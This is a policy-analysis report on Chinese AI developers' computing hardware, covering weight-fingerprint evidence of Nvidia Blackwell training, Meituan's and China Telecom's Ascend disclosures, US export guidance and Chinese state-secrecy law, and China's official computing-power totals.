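The fingerprint identifies only the chip that generated the initial weights, a tiny part of the total work. A developer could generate them on one machine and train the model on another, but would usually have little reason to. Training software normally sets the initial weights when the job starts, on the chips that will do the training. So it is reasonable to infer that Blackwells did at least the early training. But a developer could move a half-trained model to different hardware, and the final weights would carry the same fingerprint.

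Unemployment Labs acknowledges that the fingerprint supports the inference about training "without proving" it, but is less careful in its first finding, that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained". Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, points out that the models may not have been trained entirely on Nvidia chips.

Kimi K3's 152-core pattern fits the White House's claim that Moonshot had access to GB300s. It fits less well with The Information's account of eight-chip servers, which usually contain 148-core B200s or B300s. But the newer part of K2.7-Code has the 148-core pattern, so Moonshot seems to have had access to both kinds of chip. It could have started K3 on one kind and done much of the training on the other, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

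The fingerprint also provides no information about a developer's other compute. Bloomberg's sources say that Moonshot gets much of the computing power for its Kimi models from an Alibaba cluster of about 20,000 Hopper chips, according to Rambler's *Moonshot получила доступ к кластеру из 20 тысяч чипов Nvidia*. Alibaba said reports that it had supplied Moonshot with H200s were unfounded. If the cluster exists, it is several times larger than DePue's best estimate for K3's training run, and K3's weights contain no sign of it.

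The weights also can't show where a chip was, who owned it or how the developer got access to it. A GB300 in Thailand and a smuggled GB300 in Inner Mongolia would leave the same trace. This is the main reason the study does not establish a violation of export controls. All six models also came out before the November 2026 rule on remote access. Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported a US licence for any of the four developers to receive Blackwell chips in China, so it would be hard to explain lawfully how they had such chips there, but the method can't show that they did.

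For models trained on Hopper chips, the method reveals even less about where the chips came from. The H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 cores and leave the same fingerprint, although US rules have treated the three chips differently. The test on V3 therefore supports DeepSeek's statement that it used Hopper chips, but does not show whether they were the H800s it named or the H100s that SemiAnalysis thought it also had.

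Outsiders can't use this method on closed models, because it requires the weights. Even open weights may lack a readable trace, and DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed it, used a different seed or different software, or generated the starting values on another kind of chip. A US official cited in The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* had predicted that DeepSeek would scrub V4 too. If it did try, it missed this trace.

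Developers should be able to remove the trace easily now that they know about it. They could overwrite the unused rows before publication, though the fainter resemblance in the other weights might survive. They could also prevent the trace, with very little extra effort, by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The method is therefore likely to be most reliable for models released before 12 November 2026. The absence of a trace in later models will be hard to interpret, because a careful developer with lawful chips might remove it too.

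### Checks and replies since publication

DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he has not named them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. The researchers are presumably well qualified, but they work for direct competitors of the Chinese developers. Without names or a written review, outsiders can't tell what they checked.

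Soha also cites New Runtime's analysis of the public code, dated 14 November. At that time, the repository contained data for five sets of weights, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers the scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request. No named outside group appears to have fully replicated the tests by early December.

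This is a weakness, but a less serious one than the secrecy around most allegations about Chinese chips. The models are free to download, PyTorch is public and anyone can rent a B300. Unlike anonymous officials, DePue has made a precise claim that a competent critic could cheaply disprove if it were wrong. The V4-Flash result deserves a good deal of confidence even before replication, because of its bit-for-bit match and the test against AMD. The V4-Pro result needs an outside check more.

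The Vanguard USA found no comment from the four companies. The closest thing to a reply came from Moonshot two days before the study, when it disputed documents reported by Bloomberg in which it agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in China, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 B300s, far too few for DePue's estimate of K3's training run and the wrong type of chip for K3's fingerprint.

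The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them. If so, most large Chinese models should carry some kind of Nvidia fingerprint, which is consistent with what DePue found.

### Identifying chips from a model's answers

An earlier method, described in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025), does not need published weights. It is meant to help customers who pay for access to a model on an H100 but cannot tell whether the provider is using cheaper hardware. Calculations vary slightly depending on the GPU and the software running on it, which leaves small numerical differences in a model's outputs. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise these patterns and tested it on models running on real hardware.

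Researchers with access to the model itself could tell GPUs apart with between 83.9% and 100% accuracy. When they could only send inputs and read the outputs, as an outsider would with a closed model, their accuracy was at best three times that of random guessing. With ten possible chips, for example, they would be right at most 30% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' test also identifies the chip running the model, not the one that trained it. Moonshot reportedly relies heavily on H20s to serve Kimi K3, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Even a perfect version of the test would then detect H20s, which China could once import legally, while the model's weights point to Blackwell.

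## What developers disclose when the chips are Chinese

Chinese developers who stay silent because they fear trouble over American chips should be willing to discuss Chinese ones. Chinese officials want large models trained on domestic hardware, so a lab that manages it has a reason to publicize it. Some labs now name their Chinese chips and say how many they used. But Meituan, which claims one of the largest training runs on such hardware, has not said who made its chips.

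### What Meituan said about LongCat-2.0

Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. In the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the company gives the model's size as 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for any one token. It adds that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days". The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

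or about three times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

Meituan gave the number of chips as "over 50K AI ASICs" in its launch post. According to GMT8 Press, unnamed sources had already told a Chinese news outlet in April, when Meituan released a preview of the model, that the number was 50,000 to 60,000. The two figures agree, but both may come from the same people.

Meituan's post is much vaguer about which chips it used. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, found that it doesn't name the chips' vendor or use the words "domestic", "China" or "Chinese". It mentions Nvidia twice, both times as a comparison. Yet a company statement covered in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* called the 50,000 chips domestic. Meituan may have worded the two texts for different readers.

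Meituan also left out how long the run took, what utilisation the chips achieved and how much time it lost to failures, as Cunningham points out. LongCat-2.0 came with a blog post instead of a technical report. A year earlier, the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) did give a training time, 30 days for a smaller model on unnamed "accelerators".

Even the chip count is somewhat unclear. Nugraha notes that one sentence in Meituan's post mentions "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", each with up to 48 machines. Ten thousand full superpods with eight chips per machine would hold 3.8 million chips, so Meituan presumably meant tens of thousands of chips.

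Nobody outside Meituan is known to have checked its hardware claim. The missing Nvidia fingerprint that Unemployment Labs reported fits the company's account but does not prove it. The Chinese chip companies Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX promptly said that their hardware supports the model, according to Caixin Global (2026). That means their chips can run the model, but it does not show which of them, if any, trained it.

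### Narrowing down the chip

The best clue to which chips Meituan used is its complaint that they had "significantly less per-device memory than an H800 (80 GB)". Cunningham thinks this rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 GB, and the newer 950 series, which has at least 112 GB. He concludes that Meituan probably used the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

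This depends on what Meituan counts as a device. The 910C has two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package, each with its own 64 GB of memory. If Meituan counted each die as a separate device, the memory figure fits the 910C just as well. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that many people in the AI community have concluded that the chip is the 910C, based on this and the cluster's network speed. It also stresses that neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

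The size of Meituan's superpods also suggests that they use 910Cs. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of these chips, the same number as in 48 machines with eight chips each. Meituan could have built superpods of that size from other chips, but an exact match by coincidence seems unlikely.

Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation, based on a Huawei training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and that the cluster was making progress for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. As a further test, the table applies both assumptions and the approximate chip speeds given earlier to three readings of "50,000".

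| What Meituan may have counted | H100-equivalents | Days of training | Accelerator-days, by Meituan's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Ascend 910Bs | 16,000 | 32–61 | 1.6–3.0 million |
| 50,000 dies in 25,000 Ascend 910Cs | 20,000 | 26–49 | 1.3–2.4 million |
| 50,000 whole Ascend 910Cs | 40,000 | 13–24 | 0.6–1.2 million |

Cunningham's own base case is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days. "Millions of accelerator-days" fits the first two rows well but the third poorly. However, a large cluster might well run at less than 30% utilisation, which would raise all the figures. The calculation cannot distinguish a 910B from half a 910C.

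Other makers are harder to exclude. Cunningham puts Cambricon's 2025 shipments at 142,000 accelerators, which would be enough for a cluster of this size. Biren, another Chinese chip company, is an unlikely supplier because it had disclosed only a little over 10,000 deployed chips. The software for serving the model is weak evidence for Huawei. Nugraha lists a recipe from the open-source project SGLang for running LongCat-2.0 on Huawei's Atlas A2 servers, and SGLang labels its software for one of those servers "910b". But SGLang also has recipes for four Nvidia chips.

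Huawei is therefore the most likely maker, and the 910C seems at least as likely as the 910B. Because of this uncertainty, estimates of Meituan's compute stock based on the same published count could range from 16,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents.

### Developers that name the chip

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, was more open. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), its AI laboratory reports pre-training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Its engineers chose 45 layers instead of 60 partly because the 910C is good at large matrix multiplications but relatively short of memory bandwidth, and they say the change raised training throughput by about 10%. They also say the 8,192 chips came from a larger production cluster, so China Telecom has more chips than it used for this model.

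Smaller projects can be just as specific. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an image-generation model, names the K100, a chip from the Chinese designer Hygon, and lists 56 machines with four chips each, or 224 in all. A cluster of that size is unlikely to concern US officials, but the report shows that disclosing exact chip names and counts is not taboo among Chinese developers.

Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, is the best-known company to name Huawei. Hugging Face's study of training hardware searched model cards, linked papers and code repositories for terms such as "ascend" and "mindspore" (Huawei's framework for building AI models). Zhipu was the only notable lab it found that recorded using Ascend in its training documentation. The researchers collected their sample in May 2026, before China Telecom's report came out. They also note that some companies mention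 their hardware only in Chinese-language announcements, which the search did not cover.

The Commerce Department had put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's military. The listing cut Zhipu off from legal supplies of controlled US chips, so the company had less to lose by advertising a partnership with Huawei. US regulators had revoked the operating licence of China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021. Both companies had faced US penalties before they described their Ascend clusters, though two cases are only weak evidence of a pattern.

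Zhipu's openness has limits. It said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Huawei's Ascend servers, but that model has 16 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading language model. The newest Zhipu language models that Unemployment Labs could read match Nvidia's Hopper chips. A company that names Ascend for one model may still depend on Nvidia for the models that matter most to its business, so readers who see only the Huawei announcement could easily be misled.

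### DeepSeek-V4 and the word "optimised"

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Cunningham. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support V4. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei did not identify the stage in its statement. Hugging Face found no mention of Ascend training in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports.

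A developer can optimise a model for a chip without training it on that chip. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) write that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference (running the finished model to answer users) on Ascend. DeepSeek's announcement would be accurate even if it had trained V4 entirely on Nvidia hardware.

DeepSeek seems unlikely to have pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips, given the Blackwell fingerprint in the model's weights. DeepSeek also trains its models in an 8-bit number format that the 910C does not support directly. The 950 series does, but Huawei planned to release the first of those chips in early 2026, which left very little time for a large pre-training run before April.

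In post-training with reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating answers (inference), the task at which Huawei's chips are most competitive. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers about three times as much inference as the Ascend 950DT, but eight to ten times as much training on a large model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from an outside team, describes updating all of V4's parameters on an Ascend system, which shows that the model can be trained further on Huawei hardware. None of this proves that DeepSeek post-trained V4 on Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks that the 16,000 Ascend chips allocated to DeepSeek could handle its users' requests and much of its post-training, but he finds no evidence that they were used for pre-training.

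DeepSeek may have tried harder to train on Huawei chips than this suggests. Hugging Face cites a 2025 report that Chinese authorities urged the company to train its next model on them, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training after several failures. If that is right, DeepSeek had good reason to publicise the work that suited Huawei's Ascend chips and say little about the rest.

### Clues in job advertisements

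Companies have to tell job applicants things they leave out of technical reports. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026 and read them for signs of each company's hardware and strategy.

In one job advertisement, ByteDance sought an engineer to use Nvidia's CUDA and TensorRT-LLM software to speed up its main system for running language models. Wu and colleagues call this a "smoking gun" for continued use of Nvidia chips in inference. In another, ByteDance promised priority to applicants who knew how to optimise training or inference on Ascend or Cambricon chips. Zhipu boasted in an advertisement that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but did not say whose.

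Wu and colleagues guess from such advertisements that Chinese labs rarely pre-train large models on domestic chips. They allow for exceptions in post-training and in small models like GLM-Image, which they think is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest model.

A job advertisement is decent evidence that a company uses or wants to use a particular chip, since it would gain little by hiring the wrong specialists, but it is poor evidence of how many it has. A company with 500 Ascend chips and one with 50,000 might publish the same advertisement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need compute figures to tell how close the labs are to independence from Nvidia. They also found nothing about renting chips abroad. DeepSeek had only 47 postings in the sample. One was for a data centre job in Inner Mongolia, where a US official had alleged that DeepSeek kept its Blackwells,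 but the reported details do not connect the job to any particular chip.

Six days after the study came out, Meituan, which was not among the six companies sampled, announced that it had pre-trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips. Wu and colleagues had considered such large domestic runs rare. One exception doesn't refute their guess about what labs usually do, but it shows that a survey of six companies can miss a run of this size.

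### Huawei's roadmap and its missing production figures

Huawei said very little about its AI chips for several years after the US put it on the Entity List in 2019. It sold the 910B and 910C without the detailed public specifications that such chips normally come with, which is one reason the published speeds vary.

Huawei became more open about its AI chips in September 2025. Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, told the company's annual conference in Shanghai that two versions of the Ascend 950 would appear in 2026, followed by the 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028. He gave their speeds in 8-bit arithmetic as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 trillion operations per second, respectively. Xu also announced plans for linked systems of 8,192 and later 15,488 chips, and said that Huawei had developed its own high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor that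 supplies it with data.

A roadmap like this helps sell chips. Developers need to know what is coming before they rewrite their software for it, and officials deciding whether to keep Nvidia out need some assurance that a substitute will arrive. Xu did not say how many chips Huawei would produce, the figure outsiders most want for estimating China's total compute stock.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. SemiAnalysis has forecast that Huawei could make "millions of chips" in a year before running short of high-bandwidth memory.

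The estimates disagree partly because some count dies and others count chips. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies could make at most 800,000 910Cs. Stockpiled dies account for another part of the disagreement. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than two million 910B dies that reached Huawei through intermediaries. Huawei can package those dies without making new ones, so an estimate of what Chinese factories can produce may be much lower than the number of chips Huawei can ship.

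The people making the estimates have interests too. Kessler was defending export controls, and a low figure makes them look effective. Nvidia has an incentive to give a high figure, because blocking its sales to China looks pointless if Huawei is strong. SemiAnalysis sells supply-chain data and has less obvious reason to favor a high or low figure, but outsiders can't check its model.

LongCat-2.0 allows a very rough check on Kessler's estimate. If Meituan, which is best known for food delivery, used 50,000 910Bs, they would equal a quarter of his maximum for Huawei's annual output. If it used 25,000 910Cs, the share would be an eighth. Meituan could have built up its cluster over several years, so neither figure contradicts Kessler, but clusters of this size are easier to explain if Huawei produced more than he thought or had a large stockpile.

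### Why an Ascend chip can also be a legal risk

US rules can apply to a chip designed by a Chinese company and made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made abroad with certain US software or equipment may need a US licence, and almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools. Such a licence is especially hard to get when Huawei is involved, because the company is on the Entity List.

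On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance that applied this reasoning to Huawei's Ascend chips. It said that Huawei had probably had the 910B, 910C and 910D designed or produced in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 bans knowingly using, buying, financing or servicing goods that violate these controls. A company could therefore break US law by training a model on one of these chips, even if neither the company nor the chip has ever been in the United States. The guidance's main exception was for obtaining a chip solely to analyse or test it.

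BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks of using them. The change mattered less than it seemed to, because BIS still warned companies in the guidance itself that they could face criminal or administrative penalties.

It is unclear how much force the guidance still has. It set out how BIS interpreted existing regulations and had no expiry date. It did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, so the end of that rule would not have cancelled it. It is also unclear whether BIS would now try to punish a Chinese company for using Chinese chips in China. BIS would have trouble collecting evidence or a fine there, but it could still put the company on the Entity List or act against its business abroad.

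China's commerce ministry responded on 21 May 2025 by warning that anyone who carried out the US guidance, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Chinese developer that publicly gave up Ascend because of the guidance could therefore face legal trouble in China.

Some companies have more to fear from the US government than others. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when BIS published the guidance, and China Telecom named the 910C in November 2026 despite the guidance. Meituan has more to lose because it has foreign shareholders and delivery businesses outside mainland China. By writing "AI ASIC superpods", it could claim to have managed without Nvidia and avoid naming a chip on BIS's list. But Meituan has not explained the wording, and its supplier may have asked to stay anonymous.

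## State secrecy law and official computing figures

No public Chinese rule forbids companies like Meituan from saying what chips they have, but they might also be keeping quiet because of legal risk. The secrecy and espionage laws are broad, and officials decide case by case what they cover, so people can have good reason to stay silent even about information that no law clearly makes secret. The government publishes a national total for AI computing power every few months but does not say who owns it or which chips provide it.

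### How information becomes a state secret

The National People's Congress' revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) took effect on 1 May 2024. Article 13 lists the fields in which information can be a state secret if its release might harm national security or interests. The fields include national defence, science and technology, and economic and social development, and the secrecy authorities can add "other matters". A list of China's largest AI clusters could fall under several of these fields. According to Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, the revision kept the law's original definition of a state secret, which covers a broad range of topics.

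Under Article 2, information in one of these fields is a state secret only if someone has classified it through a legal procedure. The national secrecy bureau, often together with the ministry responsible for a field, draws up a catalogue of that field's secret matters. Offices with the power to classify then apply the catalogue to their own documents, setting a secrecy level, an expiry date and a list of who may see each one. Central and provincial bodies have this power, as do city governments for anything below top secret, and they can delegate it to other organisations.

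Most of these catalogues are hard for outsiders to see, but the Chinese government's *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密目录* (2020), which covers surveying and mapping, is public. It defines secrets very precisely. For example, gravity data is secret if its resolution is finer than 5 by 5 arcminutes and its accuracy is better than 5 milligals. A catalogue for computing could set a similar threshold, perhaps by making the exact location of a cluster secret if it has more than a certain number of chips.

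No such catalogue is public, but a secret one could exist. Two of the first eight entries in the surveying catalogue are marked only "omitted". Article 8 of the secrecy bureau's classification rules, in force since May 2025, allows a whole catalogue to be secret (国家保密局, *国家秘密定密管理规定*, 2025).

However, a secret rule against disclosing any chip count at all is unlikely. China Telecom is state-owned and presumably handles some classified work, in which case it has to check its publications for secrets. Yet it disclosed that it trained a model on 8,192 Ascend chips. A secret rule could still cover bigger clusters or particular sites.

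Article 29 of the 2025 rules also bars officials from classifying commercial secrets, or information whose spread they cannot control, as state secrets. A private lab's chip count is normally a commercial secret. If the lab bought H200s under a US licence, Nvidia and the Commerce Department know about the purchase, so the Chinese authorities could hardly control who learns of it.

Information that is not in the catalogues can still be protected in two ways. First, if uncatalogued information meets the law's definition of a state secret, the office that finds it must protect it immediately and report it within ten working days, and the secrecy authorities then have another ten to decide. This procedure is in the State Council's 2024 implementing regulations, which 云阳县信访办公室 (2024), a county petitions office, forwarded to its staff in full. Second, under Article 35 of the 2025 rules, data that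 becomes sensitive at a certain precision or scale must be protected while the responsible ministry decides whether to classify it. A ministry that combined every company's chip count in one table might therefore have to treat the table as secret, even though each count was only a commercial secret before.

### Work secrets

The 2024 law also protects work secrets, a much looser category. Under Article 64, these are matters that an organisation produces or obtains in its official work, that are not state secrets, and whose release would have some adverse effect. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) compares this with an October 2023 draft, which limited the harm to the organisation's work, national security or the public interest. The final text dropped that limit, so almost any harm could qualify.

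The implementing regulations require central ministries to define the work secrets in their own sectors, and provide for disciplinary action over serious leaks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees computing infrastructure, could define data centres' chip inventories as work secrets, but it is not publicly known whether it has done so.

Article 64 covers "agencies and units", which the 2025 rules define as state bodies and organisations that deal with state secrets, so it does not cover a private AI lab with no classified work. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the provision mainly concerns government staff. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says the revised law mostly affects government agencies and companies with access to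 state secrets, but warns multinationals that they may come across protected information when dealing with those agencies and companies.

### Data that bears on national security

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, reaches further because it also covers information that is not classified. Inquirer's *China approves wide-ranging expansion of counter-espionage law*, a Reuters report, calls it the law's first update since 2014. The older version covered state secrets and intelligence, and the National People's Congress' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) adds "other documents, data, materials, or items of concern to national security". Faegre Drinker (2023) notes that the law does not define this phrase, which leaves the authorities to decide what it means.

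The law also applies when no foreign spy agency is involved. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know about China's Counter-Espionage Law* quotes a clause that covers stealing, buying or illegally providing protected data when any other foreign institution or individual carries out, instigates or funds the activity. A foreign think-tank or market research firm could therefore commit espionage by buying a spreadsheet that contains protected data. Article 14's ban on unlawfully obtaining or holding material is narrower and, in Backer's (2023) translation, covers only state secrets.

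Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This matters for export controls because a cloud company in Shanghai would probably need permission from the Chinese authorities to answer a BIS request for its customer list. But Article 36 does not stop the company from publishing the same list on its website, where BIS could read it. It also does not cover records stored in Malaysia, where BIS's new rule on remote access will have most of its effect.

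In April 2026 the State Council added rules on supply chains that could affect people who trace where chips came from. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026) announced the rules, the 18-article Order 834, on 7 April. CISTEC's *中国『産業チェーン・サプライチェーンの安全に関する国務院の規定』を公布* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese export-control body, says Article 13 states that the authorities will act against anyone who unlawfully collects information about supply chains in China.

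Because Article 13 uses the word "unlawfully", it seems to depend on other laws to define which research is illegal, so it may add little in strictly legal terms. Lawyers are still taking it seriously. Squire Patton Boggs describes the order as restricting supply-chain research in China, and Huld (2026) reports in *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations* that foreign companies fear it could entangle people who investigate Chinese supply chains. Faegre Drinker (2026) advises clients to check whether supply-chain data might contain state secrets or "important" data, a category that Chinese regulators also protect.

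Order 834 also allows officials to question a foreign company and copy its records if it breaks off normal business with Chinese companies and damages their supply chains. A foreign cloud provider that drops its Chinese customers because of BIS's November rule might fit that description. A week later, the State Council issued Order 835, which adds to China's powers to retaliate against foreign sanctions and companies that carry them out, according to Debevoise (2026).

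### An engineer, an official and an analyst

If a private lab does no classified work, Chinese secrecy law probably doesn't prevent its engineers from stating the size of its training cluster in a technical report. DeepSeek published the size of its V3 cluster in December 2024, and there is no public sign that anyone was punished. Engineers' employment contracts are likely to be a bigger obstacle.

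If the lab has, say, a military contract and the engineer works in a classified post, the engineer would need permission to travel abroad and would face limits on travel and new jobs for a time after leaving the post. The lab would also have to review the report for secrets before publishing it.

Even an engineer who does no classified work has more reason to be careful about emailing a computing figure to an American researcher than about publishing it. The email would answer a foreign organisation's request, which brings it closer to the espionage clause. It would still be illegal only if the figure bore on national security and the engineer had no right to give it out. But the engineer cannot look up whether a cluster of 2,000 or 50,000 chips bears on national security, and a wrong guess could lead to prison, so a cautious person would not send the email.

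An official at a state data centre faces much clearer restrictions. Article 42 of the implementing regulations requires state bodies to review every item of information before publishing it. The data centre's chip inventory may well be a work secret, since its release could embarrass the centre or expose a supplier to US sanctions. An official who gives it to a journalist without approval may face disciplinary action, even though nobody classified it.

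Under the 2025 rules, officials can face discipline for classifying information that should be open or for failing to classify information that should be secret. But an official who doesn't answer a question hasn't classified anything, so avoids both risks.

An analyst at a foreign research firm might want to buy a list of a data centre's customers from a Chinese broker. If the list contains state secrets, the purchase is plainly illegal. If it doesn't, the analyst has to judge whether the authorities might think it concerns national security, and they may well think so if it shows which labs use American chips. The broker in China faces more risk than an analyst who never goes there, but the authorities can still act against the analyst's firm. According to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, China took countermeasures in 2023 against a US data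 firm that it accused of collecting sensitive information about Xinjiang and supporting US sanctions.

The main problem for engineers and analysts is that nobody can say in advance which computing figures count as state secrets, whereas data centre officials have a duty not to disclose such figures.

### The national total

Chinese officials talk quite freely about the country's total computing power. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at MIIT, told a press conference that China had 1,882 EFLOPS (exaflop/s) of "intelligent" computing capacity, meaning capacity for AI, at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). CGTN (2026) reports that the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and that more than 80% of the capacity is in eight national hubs.

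The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the total with the combined speed of China's machines on the TOP500 list, which was about 6,000 times lower. The two are not directly comparable, as the article acknowledges, because the list uses 64-bit arithmetic and lacks most of China's largest machines. China is more open than the United States about its national total. The Star notes that the United States publishes no such figure because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure.

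The table shows the official totals and converts the 16-bit figures into H100-equivalents.

| End of | "Intelligent" capacity (EFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | not comparable | MIIT |
| June 2025 | about 789 | 0.80 million | calculated from the growth rate for June 2026 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | MIIT |
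| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | MIIT |
| July 2026 | about 2,450 | 2.48 million | National Data Administration |

The first row comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the December 2025 figure from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the June 2026 figure from Digital China Summit (2026). *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports the July figure, a 177% year-on-year increase in the June total, and a new target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030.

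A change of unit is the obvious explanation for the almost ninefold rise in China's official AI computing total in the first half of 2025. Actual capacity did not grow that much. Older totals were probably in 32-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do much more slowly than 16-bit. An H100's ordinary 32-bit peak is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak, and an H20's is a little under a third. IDC's figure for the end of 2024, which Pilz and colleagues used to check their dataset, was 725 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, eight times the official figure of 90 EFLOPS. A mixture of chips would produce about that ratio.

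Comparing official figures from before and after the change in series gives misleading results. China had planned to reach 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with AI accounting for 35%, or 105 EFLOPS. The 1,590 EFLOPS reported at the end of that year would be about 15 times the AI target. The older series goes back at least to a Chinese white paper, translated by CSET, that put the country's total at 135 EFLOPS in 2020. MIIT and several other agencies set annual targets in an appendix to MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, so planners seem to need regular figures for their own use.

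Growth within the new series is also uneven. Capacity grew by about 100 EFLOPS a month in the first half of 2026, then by 265 EFLOPS in July. The June and July figures come from different agencies, which may not count the same facilities.

The growth in the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. Capacity roughly doubled, adding the equivalent of about 810,000 H100s. Bloomberg's sources put Huawei's 910C output for all of 2025 at around 300,000 chips, equivalent to only 240,000 H100s. Other Chinese chips, H20s and smuggled chips must account for some of the difference. But some of it may be older equipment that officials were counting for the first time, and the totals don't separate this from new chips.

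### Why the totals don't show who has which chips

The same total could come from very different numbers and types of chips. At the peak speeds given earlier, 2,450 EFLOPS could come from 2.5 million H100s, 3.1 million Ascend 910Cs or 16.6 million H20s. The actual stock is a mixture of these and other chips, in proportions that the total doesn't show. The total also presumably leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which by one estimate make up about 30% of their computing power.

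At the end of June, China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, or at least 520,000 cards in total, according to official figures from Digital China Summit. That many H100s would provide about 514 EFLOPS, or 24% of the national total, while the same number of H20s would provide under 4%. Digital China Summit also puts the utilisation of data-centre racks at 71.4%, but a rack in use can hold almost any kind of server.

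Regional figures help only a little. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025. That would be about 4% of the national total, which is surprisingly low for a rich province that claims to be among the leaders. The share may look low because Jiangsu was still using the older unit.

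The government probably keeps much more detailed records than it publishes. CGTN reports that a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS, which is 73% of the March total. Such a platform sends computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity, so its operators need to know where that capacity is and roughly what hardware provides it. According to EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity*, MIIT began a project in February 2026 to create a "single ledger" of the country's computing power. It is unclear how officials count the 27% not yet connected.

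The secrecy rules treat combined data as potentially more sensitive than its parts, yet the government has published the combined figure for computing power and not the parts. This makes sense if the sensitive facts are who owns the chips and who made them. Releasing more would be legally simple, since the authorities that classify information can also declassify it.

### Tenders and approvals in Xinjiang

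Local governments publish much more specific documents than the national totals. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to report on plans for data centres in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Local governments there had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024 alone, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The projects were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in total. The companies' investment plans named the H100 and H200, which they could not legally import without a US licence.

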